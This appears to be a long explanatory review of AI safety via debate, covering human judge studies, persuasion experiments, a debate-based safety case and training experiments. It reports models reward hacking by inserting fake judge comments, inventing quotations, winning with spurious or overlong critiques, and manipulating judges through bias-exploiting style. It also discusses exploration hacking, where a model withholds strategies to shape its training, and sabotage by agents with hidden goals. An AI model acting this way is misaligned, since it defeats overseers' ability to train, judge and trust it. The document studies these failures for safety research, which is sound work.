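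Dai also worries about questions that nobody has considered before. People handle these with something like philosophical reasoning, which is slow, and he thinks people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Debaters could lead a judge to such questions during training, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. At worst, he says, this might look like a "jailbreak" of a person, similar to the prompts that make a language model ignore its rules.

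Irving broadly agrees that this could happen. He hopes for protocols that report uncertainty when the induced questions differ too much from the natural ones on which people are mostly right. He also suggests formalizing parts of a subject. People would check a specification against their judgment on familiar questions, and the debate would then rely on it for less familiar ones. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formalization is correct, and that formal theories of rational choice have looked good at first and failed on closer examination.

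Irving compared the situation to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales, but which physicists have tested within a known range. A judge who can't follow the better theory may still be able to tell whether a question lies outside that range. If it does, the AI system would decline to answer, and people would have to do without knowledge that the system has. Dai objected that relying on a theory with known errors could be disastrous if there are adversaries. Irving conceded that his proposal fails if people need the better theory to keep up in a contest between AI systems, but he thinks there is a fair chance that they won't need it.

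His proposal amounts to pessimism about the judge. The developers give up answers they can't vouch for, just as a pessimistic learner passes over report C when only two people have rated it. But under his proposal someone has to notice that a question is unfamiliar, and the judge may be the least likely to notice.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single ε is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and those mistakes go in all directions, but a manipulated person makes mistakes in a direction the manipulator can predict. Experiments on real judges have found errors of this second kind.

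### People checking a model's answer

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Many researchers took this as a good sign for human oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong, and that people who sent none were the most accurate.

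Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person working alone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, and so scores 55%, while the model gets 70% right on every kind of question. If the person copies the model on the 60% they don't know, the pair scores 82%. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the pair scores the same as the model and catches none of its errors. The pattern disappeared on a reading task where time was too short for anyone to know the answers.

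In their own main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each got 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and knew that these answers were usually, but not always, right. They then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

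The group with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so always copying them would have worked at least as well. Participants also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though less so in those cases. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, domain experts later judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer.

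This is strong evidence that raters are unreliable when they judge whole answers in an unfamiliar field, but it is weaker evidence about H. Participants had to find the flaw themselves, which is Bob's job in a debate, and a debate would have ended with one disputed sentence. An earlier experiment with 192 people was a little closer to debate, because half of them read a short argument for each of the two answers. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for people without the arguments and 75% for the model alone. But nobody could challenge the arguments, and nothing narrowed the question down.

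### Debate against one-sided advice

Experiments on debate usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be correct 50% of the time.

Debate's early successes were in reading comprehension. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how competitive debaters, about half of New York University's team, argued about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge quotations, which the judge knew were genuine. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Khan and colleagues repeated this with language models as debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, whereas with consultancy they became less accurate.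 But the model judge in that comparison was easy to exploit, since it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Weaker models stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but it had little or no advantage on the other tasks.

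Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which side to defend, which is closer to real use. The model judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In a debate where one side had chosen its answer, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Reading comprehension is the task most like the theory, because a quotation is a small piece of evidence, a program guarantees that it is genuine, and the judge only has to decide what it implies. In the other tasks, the judge reads arguments about facts or reasoning that she can't look up. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a related finding from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers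 from wrong ones.

Two studies have tested human judges who start with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views judged claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three contributions of at most 100 words. The study also tried language models as judges. The table gives the share of correct judgments before and after.

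| Study | Judges | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | People | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
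| | Gemma 3 (4B) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy in both studies, and one-sided advice did not. The size of the gain in the newer study should be read with some caution because the judges started below chance, either by bad luck or because the false statements sounded better. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before debate and 53 after. That change is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than flipping a coin.

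A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is far less accurate than the H of the theorems. If judges erred independently, a majority vote would need about 230 of them to be right 99% of the time, and adding judges would not remove errors caused by a shared false belief. When Carro and colleagues combined small groups of human judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3%. Letting the groups discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. A developer could discard the rest, again giving up answers for reliability.

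The results for models are a reason for caution about replacing the human judge with a model to save time. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. They tentatively suggest that Sonnet may be too close in ability to the debaters to gain from them, and that small models may be too weak to follow the arguments. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

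Each of these judges ruled on a whole claim, and nobody split the claim into parts or narrowed the exchange to something the judge could look up. The researchers chose the questions and told the debaters which side to take. Carro and colleagues note that their results therefore describe the average case, not the worst case among the claims a determined debater could steer toward. In Irving's terms, they estimated errors on something like a natural distribution.

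### What the wording can do

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that a debater can deliberately cause. They had language models debate who was guilty in short detective mysteries with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment, while the evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used that style, whether that side was right or wrong.

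The average debate would probably show a smaller shift, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the biased style had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. But a trained debater would select in the same way, so the filter may make the experiment more realistic. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the biased style, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

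Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the sides always spoke in the same order for each story, so two of the stories may have been harder.

Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who are good at mysteries may look at physical evidence more, so this doesn't prove that directing judges toward it would help. The gap is at least consistent with what the debate position predicts, since whether a particular object was in a particular room is a much smaller question than who is guilty.

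Another recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested persuasion without an opposing side in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which issues to argue and were paid for their research. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

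Much of the AI's advantage came from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practiced against it. The study shows that a single adviser with plenty to say can move a person's overall opinion more than the best human advocates can. It doesn't show that AI makes people believe false things, because policy preferences and donations have no correct answers.

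A debate that narrows to one short statement leaves little room for style to sway the judge. A word limit also reduces that room, which may be one reason Carro and colleagues' judges did not simply follow the better writer. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters, and Liu and colleagues found their effect in debates where both sides had the same number of turns. In Irving's model, H sees only the question, so style can influence H only through the question's wording. If the rules let Alice word the final question, she can also use style to reach the questions that the judge gets wrong.

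Most experiments also record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, and a judge can reject a flawed argument for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets designed to separate right verdicts from right reasons. Experts marked where each flawed solution goes wrong, and in the sets on law, surgery and Lojban they judged every sentence, about 4,800 in total. One test uses arguments that correctly call a computer program right or wrong but misidentify the error. A judge who accepts such an argument gets the verdict right but would still be a poor H, because the judge in a debate has to rule on the disputed error.

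Developers can also use rules to keep some questions away from the judge. The instructions for the model judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study in which AI judges provide the training feedback, tell it to ignore persuasive language. They also tell it to mark a mathematical solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without a complete proof, because Alice might cite theorems that don't exist. The judge then never has to decide whether an obscure theorem is real, but it also marks a correct solution wrong if the solution cites a real advanced theorem without proving it.

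## Whether training reaches the play that the theorems assume

Even if the judge never misreads a study, the complexity theorems about debate only describe what two debaters could do. Bob could name the study that Alice has misdescribed, or give honest probabilities for her sub-claims. A trained Bob will do so only if he has learned that strategy in training, and the theorems do not cover training.

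### A safety case with four claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. The developers send it a question and let it run for about 12 hours, in which it does the equivalent of one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. The sketch focuses on the risk of sabotage, such as a paper with made-up results.

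The developers train the agent by debate. To show that it is safe, they have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain more than a little by switching to any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit ε.
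4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Theorems about debate mostly support the claim that the agent is nearly always right in equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was not yet public, and assumed it would prevent obfuscated arguments when the arguments are stable. They also assumed that people's rulings, or a model's imitation of them, are reliable enough on the questions that reach the judge. Partly for this reason, they left out questions that involve value judgments. Even under these assumptions, Alice might define a term one way in one sub-claim and another way in the next, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose her.

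The claim that training has reached an equilibrium needs other evidence. A proof can show that debaters of a practical size exist who play the equilibrium. If further training brings little improvement, play has probably settled at a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from small changes to its strategy. But a local equilibrium can be bad. For example, Alice might keep misdescribing studies in a way that Bob has never learned to look for. As evidence that training can get from there to a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues note that computers can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but they call this evidence weak because debate is not such a game.

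In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and five levels, the corrected theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires that neither player can gain more than 1/409,600 by switching strategies. If Bob's last estimate is 99% and he is right to be that confident, the final ruling alone makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A developer who compared strategies by simple averaging would then need more than a billion debates to measure a difference that small. People can't judge that many debates, so a model would have to judge in their place, and the developer would need separate evidence that it rules as people would.

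The October protocol of Li and colleagues makes part of this easier, because honest play is a dominant strategy and a program could play Bob, so only Alice would have to learn. But with the same ρ and number of levels, a dishonest Alice may lose only about one debate in 1,024, so over a hundred debates she might earn exactly the same reward as an honest one.

### Where single errors are cheap

A trained agent may behave differently in deployment because the questions are new or because it only pretended to cooperate during training. Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing the training during deployment. Every answer and action is debated, and the developers update the model after every k decisions.

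Such online training works only in low-stakes settings, which Paul Christiano defined in 2021 as settings where a few decisions can do only a little damage. Let Δ be the largest loss that a single decision can cause and T the total number of decisions. If the training signal is perfect, the agent's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most on the order of

Δk√T.

Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one day of a researcher's time and the developers update the model every 100 decisions. For a million decisions, the bound without its constant is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 days, or 10% of the million days that would be lost if every decision were bad. For 100 million decisions, the bound is a million days, or 1% of the maximum loss. Mistakes become rarer because the model keeps learning from them.

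Debate does not provide a perfect signal, so Buhl and colleagues give a second version of the bound, Δk√T + Δε′T. If ε′ is 2%, the new term adds 20,000 days for a million decisions and two million days for 100 million. It exceeds the first term beyond about 25 million decisions, and it does not shrink per decision however long training continues. If one decision could leak the model or destroy the company, Δ is so large that neither version is reassuring.

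For the last claim, which concerns deliberate harm, Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes some number Z of bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for ten in each of 100 runs. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, because an agent with hidden goals would act where the judge can't catch it. The errors could well be concentrated in some runs then, so the developers would need a limit on errors within each run as well as on average.

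Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument along these lines yet. Nobody knows how to show that a model has explored its options properly. They claim that this is the main obstacle to reaching a global equilibrium, but they give no evidence and call the claim mostly a hunch. They are also not sure how to show that the judge's reasoning is stable, and they expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts. The experiments available to them mostly used a single reading-comprehension dataset and debates with few levels.

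The July 2026 repair of the prover-estimator theorem made the case against obfuscation stronger than it was in May 2025, but the case now covers fewer questions.

### Strategies that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model does, so it cannot reward Bob for an objection until he raises it. Suppose that in each debate about a certain kind of false claim, Bob has one chance in a million of raising the decisive objection. The chance that he raises it at least once is about 10% in 100,000 such debates, and it takes about three million to bring that chance to 95%.

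This can happen by accident. A model that understands its training could also do it on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. The model avoids a high-reward strategy because trying it would lead training to make the model use it more often. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it does not want people to know them. The developer sees rewards stop rising, as they would at an equilibrium.

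The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get this evidence. A trusted, weaker model could make many attempts at the same debate, and if the best of them beat the trained model, the trained model has missed something or held back. Developers could train a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring, or look inside the network for signs of missed strategies. They could also keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and treat it as a good sign if her reward hardly drops. That test assumes that Bob is willing to explore, but if he is a copy of the same model, he may avoid the same arguments that Alice avoids.

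An advantage of an exploration guarantee over a search for hidden goals is that nobody has to define deception or decide what a model really wants. The guarantee concerns only whether some other behavior would have earned more reward. But this helps only if the reward is right, because better exploration finds a judge's exploitable weaknesses sooner.

### Finding a strategy compared with covering an answer

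Prover-estimator debate requires that some strategy available to Alice answers every sub-claim correctly. Offline learning similarly assumes that the set of candidate models contains the true one. In both cases, the learner also needs evidence to identify the good candidate. In offline learning, coverage provides that evidence.

In debate, the evidence comes from the debates that the models play in training. If Bob raises the decisive objection in one debate out of a million, a strategy that always raises it has a coverage coefficient of a million relative to those debates. If he never raises it, the coefficient is infinite and the two-worlds argument applies, because the training debates don't show whether the objection would have won. So training by debate has a coverage condition too, even though the theorems about perfect play don't include one.

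The condition is harder to check than coverage of a fixed dataset, because nobody can list the arguments that a model could have made but didn't. Recorded ratings also don't depend on what the new model does. In self-play, the model produces its own evidence, so a model that hacks exploration controls what the developer sees.

But the condition may be much easier to meet. Coverage grows during self-play, because once Bob has won with an objection, he raises it more often and can improve on it, whereas a dataset with few good answers stays that way until someone adds more. Bob may also only need to point out that study 4 has no control group. If the model isn't deliberately avoiding that objection, finding it should usually be easier than collecting superhuman research reports.

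### What no-regret learning proves

Some results in game theory show when learning leads to an equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned over many rounds and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same moves by its opponent. If both players' average regret per round shrinks toward zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

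One standard algorithm keeps average regret below √(ln N / 2T) after T rounds, where N is the number of strategies and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If each strategy is a message of 1,000 bits, N is 2<sup>1000</sup>, and only about 3.5 million rounds are enough to bring the average regret below 1%. But the algorithm stores a separate weight for every possible message, and no computer can store 2<sup>1000</sup> weights.

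Xinyi Chen, Elad Hazan and colleagues (2023) and Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) look for ways around this. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), both groups give the debaters an optimization oracle, a procedure that finds strong arguments without listing every possible argument. This lets the debaters keep their regret low efficiently. Exploration is still a problem, because the oracle now has to find the objection that a trained Bob might never try.

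The guarantee also covers the average of all rounds, but developers deploy the last version of a model. Play can be balanced on average and still go in circles, as when two players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the other's last move. Finally, both papers assume that the equilibrium answer is correct and treat the rewards as a fixed table, so the debaters never have to learn what this particular judge accepts.

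### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that the debaters know the judge. They think a future AI system's advantage over people will come mostly from what it has learned about the world, and less from solving the hardest cases of problems in classes like PSPACE. A theory of debate should therefore explain how the debaters learn.

In their model, the debaters know that the real judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. Each judge in the set implies a correct answer to every question, namely the one a debater can defend against any reply. In each round a question arrives, Alice proposes an answer, the two debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count a mistake whenever Alice's answer differs from the correct one.

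Lechner and colleagues first study debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. Without random choices, the best such pair makes at most d mistakes in the worst case, where d is the debate learning dimension of the set of judges. They define d using trees of what could happen. Each branch stands for one answer and one complete exchange of arguments, followed by a verdict and the next question. Every path through a tree has to fit at least one judge in the set. For each path, they find the judge who fits it and makes the most of the pair's answers wrong, and they count those wrong answers. The depth of a tree is the smallest count on any of its paths, and d is the depth of the deepest tree. The count has to include past answers because the pair never finds out which of them were wrong.

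### When winning is the wrong target

Real debaters are supposed to compete, and Lechner and colleagues show that the usual way of defining their goals can fail. In their example, adapted to the research agent, the debaters are asked in every round whether the literature supports the assumption. Alice can answer yes or no and argue from either sample sizes or replications. One of these arguments is decisive for this judge, who then gives the correct verdict whatever Bob replies. If Alice uses the other argument, the judge sides with Bob's reply. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive or which answer is right.

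Alice picks one of the four combinations of answer (right or wrong) and argument (decisive or indecisive) at random and keeps it until she loses, then tries another. Bob wants to keep his worst-case losses low, but all his strategies are equally good by that measure, because he loses every round whatever he does if Alice is always right and argues decisively. He may therefore always agree with her. With probability ¼, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If Bob always agrees, the judge accepts her answer, so she never changes it and is wrong in every round. In expectation, the pair errs in at least a quarter of all rounds, although Alice loses at most 1.5 times on average.

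Lechner and colleagues propose regret as the goal instead. They do not hold Bob responsible for rounds in which Alice's answer is right and her argument can't be refuted. To have no regret, Bob has to object whenever an objection would work. Alice then loses with every combination except the right one. She tries 1.5 wrong combinations on average, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5 however many rounds she and Bob play.

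The general rule has a short proof. Let U be the number of rounds with a correct answer and an irrefutable argument. All mistakes happen in the other T − U rounds. One debater loses in each round, so T is the sum of their losses, and T − U is the sum of their regrets. So the number of mistakes is at most Alice's regret plus Bob's.

The example is less damaging to debate in practice than it looks. A Bob rewarded for the share of debates he wins would learn to object, because objecting wins whenever Alice uses the indecisive argument and makes no difference when she uses the decisive one. The failure comes from ranking strategies only by their worst case, which ranks a Bob who never objects as high as one who does.

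In another example, competing debaters fail even when both minimize worst-case regret. The judge always rules correctly on one question, whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is no, but for each of them Alice has to guess which of two arguments Bob can't refute. If only those other questions come up, Alice loses half the rounds on average, and no strategy has a better worst case. Flipping a coin on the question the judge always gets right doesn't make her worst case any worse, so that strategy is also optimal. But if that question comes up in every round, she is wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake because they learn the answer from the first verdict. Alice could learn from it too, but that wouldn't improve her worst case.

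Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperating debaters deserve more research. Their result shows how much a pair could learn from the judge's verdicts, but it is hard to turn into a training method because the pair has to aim for few mistakes, and neither the debaters nor the developers can observe them. If developers could count on both models to aim for the truth, they would have little need for a debate.

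### A few wrong verdicts

Lechner and colleagues also let the judge give a wrong verdict in up to k rounds, where k no longer refers to the delay between updates. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, k wrong verdicts can add on the order of k·d mistakes.

The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and exactly one of the 4d arguments convinces the judge. If the judge makes no errors, a cooperating pair can try two new arguments per round, alternate between the answers yes and no, and know the truth after 2d rounds and d mistakes. If the judge instead wrongly says no the first k times someone uses the convincing argument, the pair has to try every argument more than k times before it can rule out a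 yes. Until then it can only guess, so it makes about k·d mistakes.

If d is 20, there are 80 arguments, and five wrong verdicts (k = 5) lead to about 100 mistakes by the debaters. During the first 4kd = 400 rounds, the judge errs in at most 1.25% of rounds and the debaters in about 25%. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized method that makes at most 16kd mistakes in expectation for any set of judges, so in the worst case the number of mistakes grows like k·d.

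The errors in this proof fall exactly on the verdicts the pair would have learned from. Random errors would do less harm, but debaters who steer toward a judge's weak points could produce a pattern similar to the one in the proof. Nobody knows what d would be for a realistic set of human judges, so the result can't be used to predict an error rate. It does show that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time won't necessarily produce a model that is wrong only about 1% of the time.

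### Models that have trained by debate

Experiments can show which strategies training produces in a particular case. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate reading-comprehension questions against copies of themselves. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after this training. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the debaters learned only how to argue.

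*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, went further and had the model write its own answers. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles on competition-style math problems. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and stayed fixed throughout training. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and Alice soon surpassed that accuracy. The known answers were used only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

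| What the training rewarded | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| The judge's opinion of Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's opinion after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| A match with the known answer | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, and the team admits that it is less certain than the statistics suggest. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising, which is reward hacking, a gain in the judge's score without better answers. She began to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability is worth more than a slightly higher peak, because on a task without known answers a developer could not tell when to stop training.

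To test whether play had settled, the team also matched versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice kept improving for about 40% of the training and Bob for about 25%. After that, the win rates changed little, with no clear sign of cycles. This supports the local part of the safety case's equilibrium claim but not the global part, because accuracy leveled off below what training on known answers achieved, and the team can't explain why.

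Bob did not learn to be honest. The usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often conceded early on but rarely did by the end. He behaved the same way whether or not the instructions asked for honesty. Some of his objections pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the team set no word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favored long texts. The team thinks that training by debate will probably end in manipulation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. The team also discusses a concurrent experiment with a smaller model and easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

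Models seem to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses more easily than they learn correct mathematics. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, models trained on known answers did much worse on new problems, but models trained on the judge's opinion kept most of their reward. The team's explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost every question, while mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of questions. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, as in ordinary preference training, led to reward hacking even faster than showing it one. A critic that did not train along with Alice did not help either.

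Further runs used a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. A single critique protected this judge less well, and Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to the critique restored most of the benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that such replies had no measurable effect with untrained debaters, though its judges were not deliberately weakened. That study tested only whether a critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, and it explicitly leaves the rest of the safety case untested.

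One run bears on exploration hacking. The team instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, though she sometimes failed to hide her intention from the judge. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy ended up similar to that of a normal Alice. This is encouraging, but the team calls it a mild test. A model following an instruction to be wrong still gives a right answer now and then, which training can reinforce, but a model that deliberately avoided right answers might never give one.

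Where developers know the correct answers, they can reward a critic for being right instead of for winning. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains small models this way. The main part of the critic's training signal is its own score (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the average accuracy of the models whose answers it has read, multiplied by two. If 30% of those answers were right, a correct critic gets +1.4, and if 90% were right, it gets only +0.2. The critic learns most from cases where the others fail. This removes the incentive to fool a judge, but it doesn't help with the questions debate is meant for, where nobody knows the answers.

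In a last pair of runs, Google DeepMind's team based Bob's reward on known answers to find out why he had stopped improving. When it rewarded him for deciding correctly whether a solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When it rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly at finding arguments that would convince the judge, even though the reward was correct by construction. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.
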